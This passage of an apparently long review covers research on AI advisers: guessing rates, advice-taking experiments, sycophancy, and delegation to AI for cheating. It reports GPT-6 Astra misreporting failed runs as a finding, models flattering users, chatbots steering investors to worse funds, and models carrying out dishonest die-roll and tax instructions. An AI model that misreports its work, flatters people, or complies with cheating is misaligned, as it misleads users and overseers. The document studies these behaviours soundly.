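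In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as a major finding about what the models could do. A capable researcher would probably have asked why so many answers were blank.

These results don't contradict TasteVal. In TasteVal, a model that stops at its first attempt gets a low score, which gives it a reason to try again, whereas in Epoch's tasks it has to find the weakness itself. TasteVal also compares a model with the best of a few experts who had the same limited resources, while Epoch judges whether the work is good enough to use. A model could easily meet TasteVal's standard without producing work that Epoch would consider usable.

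*rTaste* (2026) points to the same weakness. Its agents, AI systems that carry out research tasks, read a recent paper, proposed five cheap experiments, predicted the results and chose among them. They were less good at judging their own proposals, and working as a simulated team did not measurably improve the proposals. The paper also cites a risk assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no sign that any of them let agents set its research agenda or budget.

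### Knowing when not to answer

An adviser that is often right can still do harm if it sounds equally sure when it is wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A model may answer or say that it doesn't know. The firm behind the test, Artificial Analysis, publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

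$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so "guessing rate" describes it better. It varies widely between leading models. In November 2026 it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late October. Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but it rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

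A low guessing rate doesn't make a model more reliable overall, because it ignores how much the model knows. Consider two imaginary advisers who each get 100 questions:

| Adviser | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, guesses often | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 11% |
| Knows less, guesses seldom | 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 13% |

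The second adviser has a much lower guessing rate, but its answers are slightly more likely to be wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 resembles the first adviser. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives it the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must have been wrong on about 12% of all questions. Its guessing rate was therefore roughly 57%, and about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest guessing rates, at 8%.

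Companies' own hallucination rates may measure something different from Artificial Analysis's. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2% in its launch post, then changed it to 2% the same afternoon. Artificial Analysis's 51% figure came within days of that post. These rates are too far apart to measure the same thing, so a buyer comparing models needs to know what each one is a percentage of.

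Models guess partly because most tests reward it. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one costs nothing, it always pays to guess, and developers who want high scores have little reason to discourage it, as Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *c* points and declining costs nothing. Then answering pays only if the chance of being right is greater than

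$$\frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With *c* = 1, as in the net score, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. But for someone asking whether two medicines are safe together, a wrong answer might be nine times as bad as a right one is good. That person would want an answer only if the model is more than 90% sure. Otherwise, they would want it to say nothing or refer them to a pharmacist.

A single policy on when to answer therefore can't suit everyone. A well calibrated model could instead state its confidence and let each user apply their own threshold. But whether a model's stated confidence is reliable has to be tested separately. Jev, the decision model that failed the adapted conjunction problem all 500 times, had an average confidence of about 95%.

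### When the outcome comes late or never

Quick outcomes make all of this much easier to establish. If a model is right 90% of the time, the share of right answers in *n* independent cases will usually fall within

$$\pm\, 2\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

of the true figure. That is 19 percentage points for 10 cases, 6 for 100 and 2 for 1,000. ForecastBench can collect hundreds of outcomes in weeks, and a new system appears on its preliminary table after about 10 days. A user who asks a model about two or three big decisions a year will never have enough results to tell a good adviser from a mediocre one.

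Slow outcomes are also a problem because developers replace models quickly. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If it takes five years to learn whether a model gave good advice on pensions, people will probably have stopped using that model by then.

Some decisions are hard to judge because no one sees how the rejected option would have turned out. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it turned down would have. Someone who took a model's advice to stay in a job can't see how the other job would have gone. In both cases, a bad adviser can seem reliable because its mistakes go unseen.

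When outcomes are unknown, researchers often measure a model's agreement with people instead. Anthropic did this with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, where the right answer is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time. A high score on such a test shows that a model shares the researchers' preferences, but not that it picks better research than they do. A model that did pick better research would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

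Even a decision with no clear outcome usually depends on some predictions that can be checked. Someone who asks a model whether to change careers can also ask how many applications will lead to an interview and what the first offer will pay, then compare the answers with what happens over the next few months. If the predictions are wrong, the person has a reason to doubt the career advice before resigning, though accurate predictions wouldn't prove the advice is sound.

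## How does a model's advice change a person's decision?

An accurate adviser is little use to someone who ignores it, and an inaccurate one does little harm to someone who sees through it. Psychologists usually study how people respond to advice with a simple experiment. A participant makes a judgement, receives advice and then judges again. The weight on advice measures how far the participant moved:

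$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{revised judgement} - \text{first judgement}}{\text{advice} - \text{first judgement}}$$

Suppose you think a used car is worth $8,000, a model says $10,000, and you settle on $8,600. You moved $600 of the $2,000 between your estimate and the model's, so your weight on the advice is 600/2,000 = 0.3. A weight of 0 means you kept your own figure, and 1 means you adopted the model's.

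People typically move only about a third of the way towards advice, according to the summary of earlier research in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro's *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). This is often too little. Suppose your errors and the adviser's are independent and unbiased, with variances $\sigma_y^2$ for you and $\sigma_a^2$ for the adviser. If you put weight *w* on the advice, your expected squared error is

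$$(1-w)^2\sigma_y^2 + w^2\sigma_a^2$$

which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

An adviser as accurate as you should get a weight of 0.5, and one whose typical error is half as large as yours should get 0.8. We therefore can't tell from the weight alone whether someone responded well to advice; we also need to know how good the adviser was. An average weight can also hide different behaviour. A group average of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that three people in ten adopted it completely and the rest ignored it.

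### What people prefer and what moves them

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term algorithm aversion for the habit of avoiding an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, which they called algorithm appreciation. These findings are compatible because aversion in this sense begins with a visible mistake. For example, a driver may trust a route planner over a passenger for years, then stop using it after it leads to a closed road. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, associate appreciation with structured tasks.

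People can also prefer one kind of adviser without giving its advice more weight. The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes measured both in two experiments using an investment game with real money, described in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023). The first had 138 people play 32 rounds, and the second had 578 play 26. Participants chose an investment, saw advice from an AI or a person, and then set their final investment. In the first experiment, people slightly favoured human advisers, with an average preference of 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a person). But they gave the advice an average weight of 0.43, with no detectable difference between the two sources. Only people with strong preferences gave more weight to their preferred adviser.

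Musso and Kappes published three more experiments in November 2026, with over 1,250 people. Antipov (2026) reports in *Ненавидите нейросети?* that most participants again said they preferred a human adviser, but AI advice again influenced them about as much as human advice did. People who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but low trust did not make AI advice less influential. Outside an experiment, people who distrust AI may not ask it for advice, but their distrust protects them less once they see the advice anyway, for example at the top of a page of search results. The researchers did not test whether the advice was good, so the results don't establish whether people followed it too much or too little.

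People may still favour a person they know. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes an experiment in which 376 people considered a choice between a US bond fund and a riskier emerging-markets fund. They were more likely to listen to their romantic partner than to an AI alone, whether or not the partner had used an AI. The relationship may matter more than the partner being human.

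### Rigged answers to logic puzzles

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool for one part of a task while still thinking about the whole, as an accountant does with a calculator. They tested for it in three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

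In Study 1, 121 people answered questions alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. It included a short explanation with each answer. Participants opened the chat on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and incorrect advice 80% of the time.

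People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who could consult a chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer (about 25 points more) and 31.5% when it had the wrong one (about 14 points fewer). These figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so the effect was larger when they did.

Average confidence was 65 out of 100 among people working alone and 77 among those with the chatbot, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Some extra confidence was justified, because people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, about 5 percentage points more than people working alone, but their confidence was about 12 points higher. In Study 3, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, and they were no less confident when the chatbot had been wrong.

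Study 2 gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. This reduced the share who solved a puzzle correctly without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. Participants under time pressure who used the chatbot at least twice were right 71% of the time when it was right and 12% of the time when it was wrong. The time limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often, but rejecting that advice helped them less. Across all the studies, hurried people who rejected wrong advice still failed to give the right answer about two-thirds of the time.

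In Study 3, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often than that group did. So they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just warier, though they still followed wrong advice more than half the time. Because they received the money and the feedback together, we can't tell which helped.

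In Shaw and Nave's study, participants who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers, which seems to conflict with Musso and Kappes's result. One possible reason is that Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have led people to report more trust.

### Is cognitive surrender irrational?

The word "surrender" suggests a failing, but Shaw and Nave say that it is "not inherently irrational". Their figures make it possible to calculate how good an adviser has to be. If the chatbot is right with probability *p* and people behave as they did in Study 1, having access to it changes their accuracy by

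$$25p - 15(1-p) = 40p - 15$$

percentage points. This is positive whenever the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time. Even the rigged chatbot, right about half the time, left people slightly better off on average. Today's leading models solve most textbook problems, so someone who adopts their answers to such puzzles without much thought will usually gain by it.

This break-even point depends on the task and on how well people do without help. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested a choice on which people do fairly well alone. Participants picked one of two funds that followed the same imaginary index. Each fund took a fixed commission *β* from every payment *x* and a share *α* of the final value, so an investor ended with

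$$(x - \beta)(1 - \alpha)\,G$$

where *G* is the total growth of one unit paid in every period, the same for both funds. For any given payment other than the one at which the funds tie, one fund is therefore better whatever the market does. Suppose fund A charges $1 and 3%, and fund B charges $3 and 1%. On payments of $50, A leaves $47.53 before growth and B leaves $46.53. On payments of $200, A leaves $193.03 and B leaves $195.03. Participants had to work out which fund was better for their own payment.

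Greubel and colleagues instructed a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini to promote one of two funds, chosen at random. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) puts the sample at 3,700 people and reports that 64% chose the better fund without advice. The chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Telling investors that their bank provided the chatbot and had a financial interest in their choice made no measurable difference. Other participants who earned a commission for steering investors had a smaller effect than the chatbot in both directions. Participants who worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's effect but did not match it.

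The general break-even point is the loss from wrong advice divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Using unrounded figures, the two sets of experiments give:

| Task | Right without advice | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Study 1 | 46% | 25.2 points | 14.3 points | 36% |
| Puzzles, Study 3, control group | 42% | 26.1 points | 11.7 points | 31% |
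| Puzzles, Study 3, money and feedback | 64% | 16.8 points | 18.7 points | 53% |
| Choice of fund | 64% | 23.6 points | 29.3 points | 55% |

People who are more accurate on their own need a more accurate adviser to benefit from advice. Someone who always adopts the adviser's answer is right as often as the adviser, so their break-even point equals their own accuracy without help. In all four rows, the break-even point is around ten points below people's accuracy without help. People therefore did somewhat better than they would have by following every answer. They rejected at least some of the bad advice, and they may have sought advice mainly when they were stuck.

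The calculation assumes that people's behaviour stays the same, but someone who finds out that an adviser is often wrong will probably check it more carefully, and someone who has used a good one for months may stop checking. The calculation also gives equal weight to a mistake caused by bad advice and a right answer gained from good advice. If the mistake matters three times as much, the break-even point rises from 37.5% to 64%, based on the rounded figures from Study 1. If it matters ten times as much, the break-even point is 86%.

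So surrender to a good adviser can be rational. More worryingly, people followed wrong answers almost as readily as right ones, and felt equally sure of both. A bank's chatbot that promotes an expensive fund could therefore do a lot of damage before customers noticed.

AI advice can also improve real investments. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied customers of a US wealth platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. It compared changes in the portfolios of investors who began using the assistant at different times. Using the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return that investors lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for those with the least diversified portfolios. The investors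 chose when to start, so some may already have been planning to reorganise their savings. But the result fits the experiments, in which people who received good advice made better choices.

### The disappearing "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer a hard question. Shaw and Nave did not measure this, but Marcoccia and colleagues did in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose details that a language model would probably get wrong, and gave participants answers from the model Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got them wrong. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know.

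In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. A repeat with prepared wrong answers ruled out technical failures as the cause, with rates of 44% and 3%. The next three studies also tested the effect of money. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost anything for declining. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

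| Study | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. The advice therefore filled gaps in their knowledge but also replaced answers that some of them would have got right. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, people's confidence when no money was at stake averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

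Money made people with access to the AI consult it less often and answer more accurately. In Study 3, for example, requests for advice fell from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. Money also made people slightly more willing to decline, although this increase was not statistically reliable in Study 2. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but they found no sign of this in any of the three studies.

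Bad advice from the AI cost people money in Study 3, though the stakes were small. Among participants with money at stake, those without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, and lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. This doesn't quite follow, because the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and most people's experience of chatbots would lead them to expect better. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone who can't remember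 the answer but can consult a usually reliable source has a good reason to give one.

The experiment does show that people have little protection when their adviser fails. Their confidence depended on having an answer, and they couldn't tell that the answer was a guess. Some leading models often guess when they don't know, as the tests of factual knowledge in the previous section showed. A person who would have admitted ignorance may repeat the model's guess as a fact. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, though that would do less harm.

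### When advice changes little

AI advice doesn't always change people's decisions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Participants either discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person first, or decided without advice. The experiment had 572 participants, about a quarter of them advisers. People rated the model as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences in donations was statistically significant.

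The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. The reported statistics imply that, compared with no advice, talking to the model changed the average donation by somewhere between a decrease of about £10 and an increase of about £1. It clearly had no large effect, which may be because the model recommended amounts not far from what people gave without advice. When it recommended an amount, the average was £36.70, compared with £35.90 for human advisers. Even someone who followed the model's recommendation exactly might have changed their donation very little.

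When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation, it adapted to what the user seemed willing to give, which is an example of sycophancy. Testing a model in isolation can therefore be a poor guide to the advice it will give users.

Advice can also reduce confidence. In an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, 440 people played a money-sharing game, predicted how much another player had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had set it above or below each person's own prediction. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports that confidence fell afterwards, and fell further among people who rejected the advice. Since everyone received advice, the experiment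 can't show how much confidence would have fallen if people had been asked twice without advice.

Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. This is how people should respond to an adviser of unknown quality. Among participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, confidence made less difference to whether they moved towards the advice.

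The experiments differ in ways that may explain much of the disagreement:

| Task | Right answer exists | Own answer before advice | Advice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Yes | Not required | Right or wrong at random | Large, confidence rose |
| Film details | Yes | Not required | Almost always wrong | Large, confidence rose |
| Investment game | Depends on returns and attitude to risk | Yes | From an AI or a person | Moderate, similar for both sources |
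| Charity donation | No | Yes | Usually close to people's own wishes | None detected |
| Predicting another player | Yes | Yes | Always contradicted the first answer | Confidence fell |

Whether people had already answered before seeing the advice seems particularly important. Someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about a puzzle has nothing to compare its answer to, so the advice may just make them feel more certain. Someone who has already committed to a prediction sees the same kind of advice as a disagreement. The type of question probably matters too, because people who can't solve a puzzle need an answer, while those deciding how much to give away already have a view about their own money.

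Stakes alone don't explain the pattern. Money made people more careful with the film questions, and money together with feedback did the same for the puzzles, but large effects remained in both. In the donation experiment, people only had a chance of winning the £97, so we can't say how they would have treated money they already had. No experiment has varied all these features one at a time, so the explanation remains tentative. People who want to know how much a model is influencing them can write down their own answer, and how sure they are of it, before asking the model.

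### Friendly chatbots and fact-checking

A conversational style can make a chatbot's false advice more believable. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, in a style that was more conversational for some participants than for others. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the information was plainly absurd (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

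Liao and Sundar also tested ways of encouraging people to check the information they were given. Some participants saw an icon warning that it might be wrong, some could click a button to verify it, some had to click the button before they could continue, and some had no such option. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

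People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the button may not have caused their lower trust. The compulsory button is a better test because both sceptical and trusting users have to check. But it would interrupt people even when the chatbot was right, and they might learn to click without reading.

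## What do people hand over to AI, and how do they act once they have?

Someone who takes a model's advice still makes the decision, even if they give it little thought. Letting the model act for them goes further, and chat histories suggest that few people had done this by late 2025, at least with their money.

### What people ask for

*From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million messages that 6,304 people in the United States and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. Half of the US users and 44% of the Indian users discussed money with a chatbot at least once. A classifier grouped these conversations by how much authority the user gave the AI. A conversation could fall into several groups, so the groups' shares add up to more than 100%.

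| What the user wanted | Example | US | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | How compound interest works | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Help with a judgement | Whether to refinance a mortgage | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Action | Cancelling a subscription | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The middle row overstates how often people ask what to decide. Its largest part, 28% of the American conversations, was about fixing problems such as a double charge. Product comparisons made up 17%, and requests for the best product or strategy 14%. Requests to choose and then act, such as finding the best savings account and moving the money there, rounded to 0%. That may reflect the limits of chatbots in 2025, few of which could move money, more than what users wanted. The classifier may also have missed some of these requests, because real ones were so rare that it learned to recognise them mostly from invented examples.

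Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer to counting decisions. It covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. In about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Health accounted for 27% of these requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%. Some users told Claude they came to it because they couldn't afford or reach a professional, so they may otherwise have had no advice.

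OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT don't separate decisions from requests for information. Its 2025 study classed 52% of conversations as "asking" and 35% as "doing", according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. "Asking" includes requests for both information and advice, while "doing" includes writing text as well as carrying out tasks.

### Which tasks people would give away

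*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI what they would delegate if a model could do everything, which usage data can't show. The survey covered 45 activities in nine areas of life. Each person rated one activity from each area on a scale from 0 (the AI should do none of it) to 4 (the AI should do all of it).

Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages, and creative work (1.93) and mental health (1.51) had the lowest. For mental health, 32% of answers gave the AI no role. For personal finance, 19% wanted the AI to do nothing and 17% wanted it to do everything.

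People were slightly more inclined to keep an activity if they worried that life would be less exciting or fulfilling without it. Each extra point of worry went with a rating 0.08 lower, compared with 0.47 higher for each extra point of trust in the AI. The result for trust is partly circular, because people who would hand over a whole task presumably trust the AI to do it. Worries about privacy made no measurable difference once the analysis accounted for people's other answers.

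The rating for learning, 2.26, is surprisingly high, since nobody can learn on another person's behalf. People were probably thinking of the work around it, such as finding exercises and tracking progress. Similarly, someone may be glad to hand over the search for a recipe but still want to cook. The survey has only about 58 ratings per activity, so it is a better guide to the broad areas people want to keep for themselves than to the particular activities.

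Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do most of a task while they keep the final say. One participant wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". But only 8.8% of the 2,156 written answers explicitly reserved the right to approve, review or veto, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result. People may have taken their final say for granted, because they were asked only how the AI should do the task. Even so, these answers are weak evidence that most users would insist on having the final say.

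### The adviser people ask and the one they let act

People may look for different qualities in an adviser and in an agent that acts for them. To test this, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people in the United States and Britain fill in a questionnaire about their values. The participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots. In one, you can go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a presentation. Someone who scored higher on caring for others than on achievement would see these replies:

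| What the chatbot shares with the user | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go | Being there shows that you care |
| Decision only | Go | Turning up strengthens your reputation |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself |

When participants chose which chatbot they would ask about a similar dilemma, they picked the one that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people value an alternative to their own view if it rests on values they hold.

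Some people may also have preferred the chatbot that shared only their reasons because it gave them a caring reason to do what they secretly wanted. The researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire and never asked what the person would actually do. Most participants put care for others above their own success, so in dilemmas like the birthday party, this chatbot usually recommended the self-interested option and justified it as caring for others. In another example, it recommends taking a promotion over time with the children because the money will support them. The preference for this chatbot was stronger in these dilemmas than in those about independence and security, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test it.

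Participants then chose one of the chatbots, or none, for new tasks such as making an apology, dividing a charity donation or screening job applicants. The chatbot that shared only their reasons lost its lead. Preferences shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the one that shared both, and no chatbot was a reliable favourite. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices for consulting, 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so differences in the tasks can't explain the gap between 12% and 38%.

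The 38% suggests that many people who would accept a model's advice would not let it act. But it is a poor forecast of how many would refuse a working agent, because all these choices were hypothetical and participants did not see how any of the chatbots would handle the new tasks.

### The adviser people like and the one that serves them

Sycophancy makes an AI adviser more likeable but less helpful. People usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, so training on their ratings can favour an answer that makes someone feel good over one that would have helped them more, for example by saving a friendship.

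Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Users there had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes one post whose writer had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

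Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where the forum had found them at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-round live chat with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much difference the sycophantic replies made, on scales from 1 to 7.

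| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply, 75% of these letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. But people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. A developer who chose between the two by user ratings would therefore pick the sycophantic replies.

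People rated a reply more highly when they thought a person had written it, but the label made no detectable difference to how much flattery affected their judgement, which fits Musso and Kappes's results.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the difference may come from criticism lowering people's confidence. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to think well of themselves, and the critical model may have led others to apologize needlessly. The evidence that flattery misleads people therefore comes mainly from the imagined conflicts. The experiment with labels repeated the basic result in new participants, but the same team ran it, and no independent group seems to have published a replication.

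Newer models may flatter less. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates can't be compared directly with the 51% on the Reddit posts, because the forum had judged all of those writers to be in the wrong. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. People pushed back most often about relationships, where Claude has only the user's side.

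Anthropic then trained Claude on invented conversations with this kind of pressure. In a relationship-advice test graded by another Claude model, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test began with real conversations in which earlier models had given in, which makes it harder for a new model to change course. But choosing cases where older models had failed also favours the newer one, since some of those failures were probably due to chance.

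Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A user who wants advice about a quarrel could therefore ask the model for arguments on the other person's side before asking who was right.

### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegation may make people more willing to act dishonestly, because they can profit from a lie without telling it themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a standard test of honesty. Participants see ten rolls of a die in private and report the results, earning one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a 6 every time earns 60.

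In one experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. The share who were honest depended heavily on how they gave the program its instructions:

| Method | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest data to train the program | About 50% |
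| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were very similar in a second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever method was available.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" knows they have asked for a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the program. Some people who chose a middle setting may not have thought of it as cheating. However, the results held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half cheated as much as they could.

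People usually instruct language models in ordinary words. When 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human agent and a model, they said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share with explicit rules. They asked for no more cheating from the model than from the person. The researchers then gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who were offered a bonus for complying, and the model and the people responded very differently. They later repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which participants declared income they had earned and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross.

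| Task | Human agents who cheated fully when told to | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Someone who wants to cheat would therefore be more than twice as likely to succeed through GPT-4 as through a person. On the die rolls, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these rates may not hold for the models of late 2026. The human agents' refusals matter however newer models behave, because a dishonest employer without a compliant model has to find a person willing to carry out the order.

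Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings in the prompt. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting, and the ban worked best at the end of the user's message. They find this discouraging because each task would need its own ban, and a user who wants to cheat won't add one.

A person who tells an agent to get the largest possible tax refund has set a goal much like the one on the dial, whoever is legally responsible for the return. An honest user, though, can add that the agent must not claim any expense without a receipt.

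## Do a person and a model decide better together than alone?

A person can share a decision with a model instead of handing it over or making it alone. Usually the model recommends something and the person makes the final decision. Two judges can do better together than either would alone if they make different mistakes and someone can tell whose answer to use in each case, but in most experiments people have found it hard to tell.

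Researchers judge a person and an AI working together by two standards. Augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than without it. Synergy means that the pair does better than either would alone. Augmentation may be enough for a hospital whose doctors must sign every diagnosis. Someone who is free to use the person, the AI or both needs synergy to justify using both, because otherwise the stronger partner would do at least as well alone.

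### The experiments of 2020 to 2023

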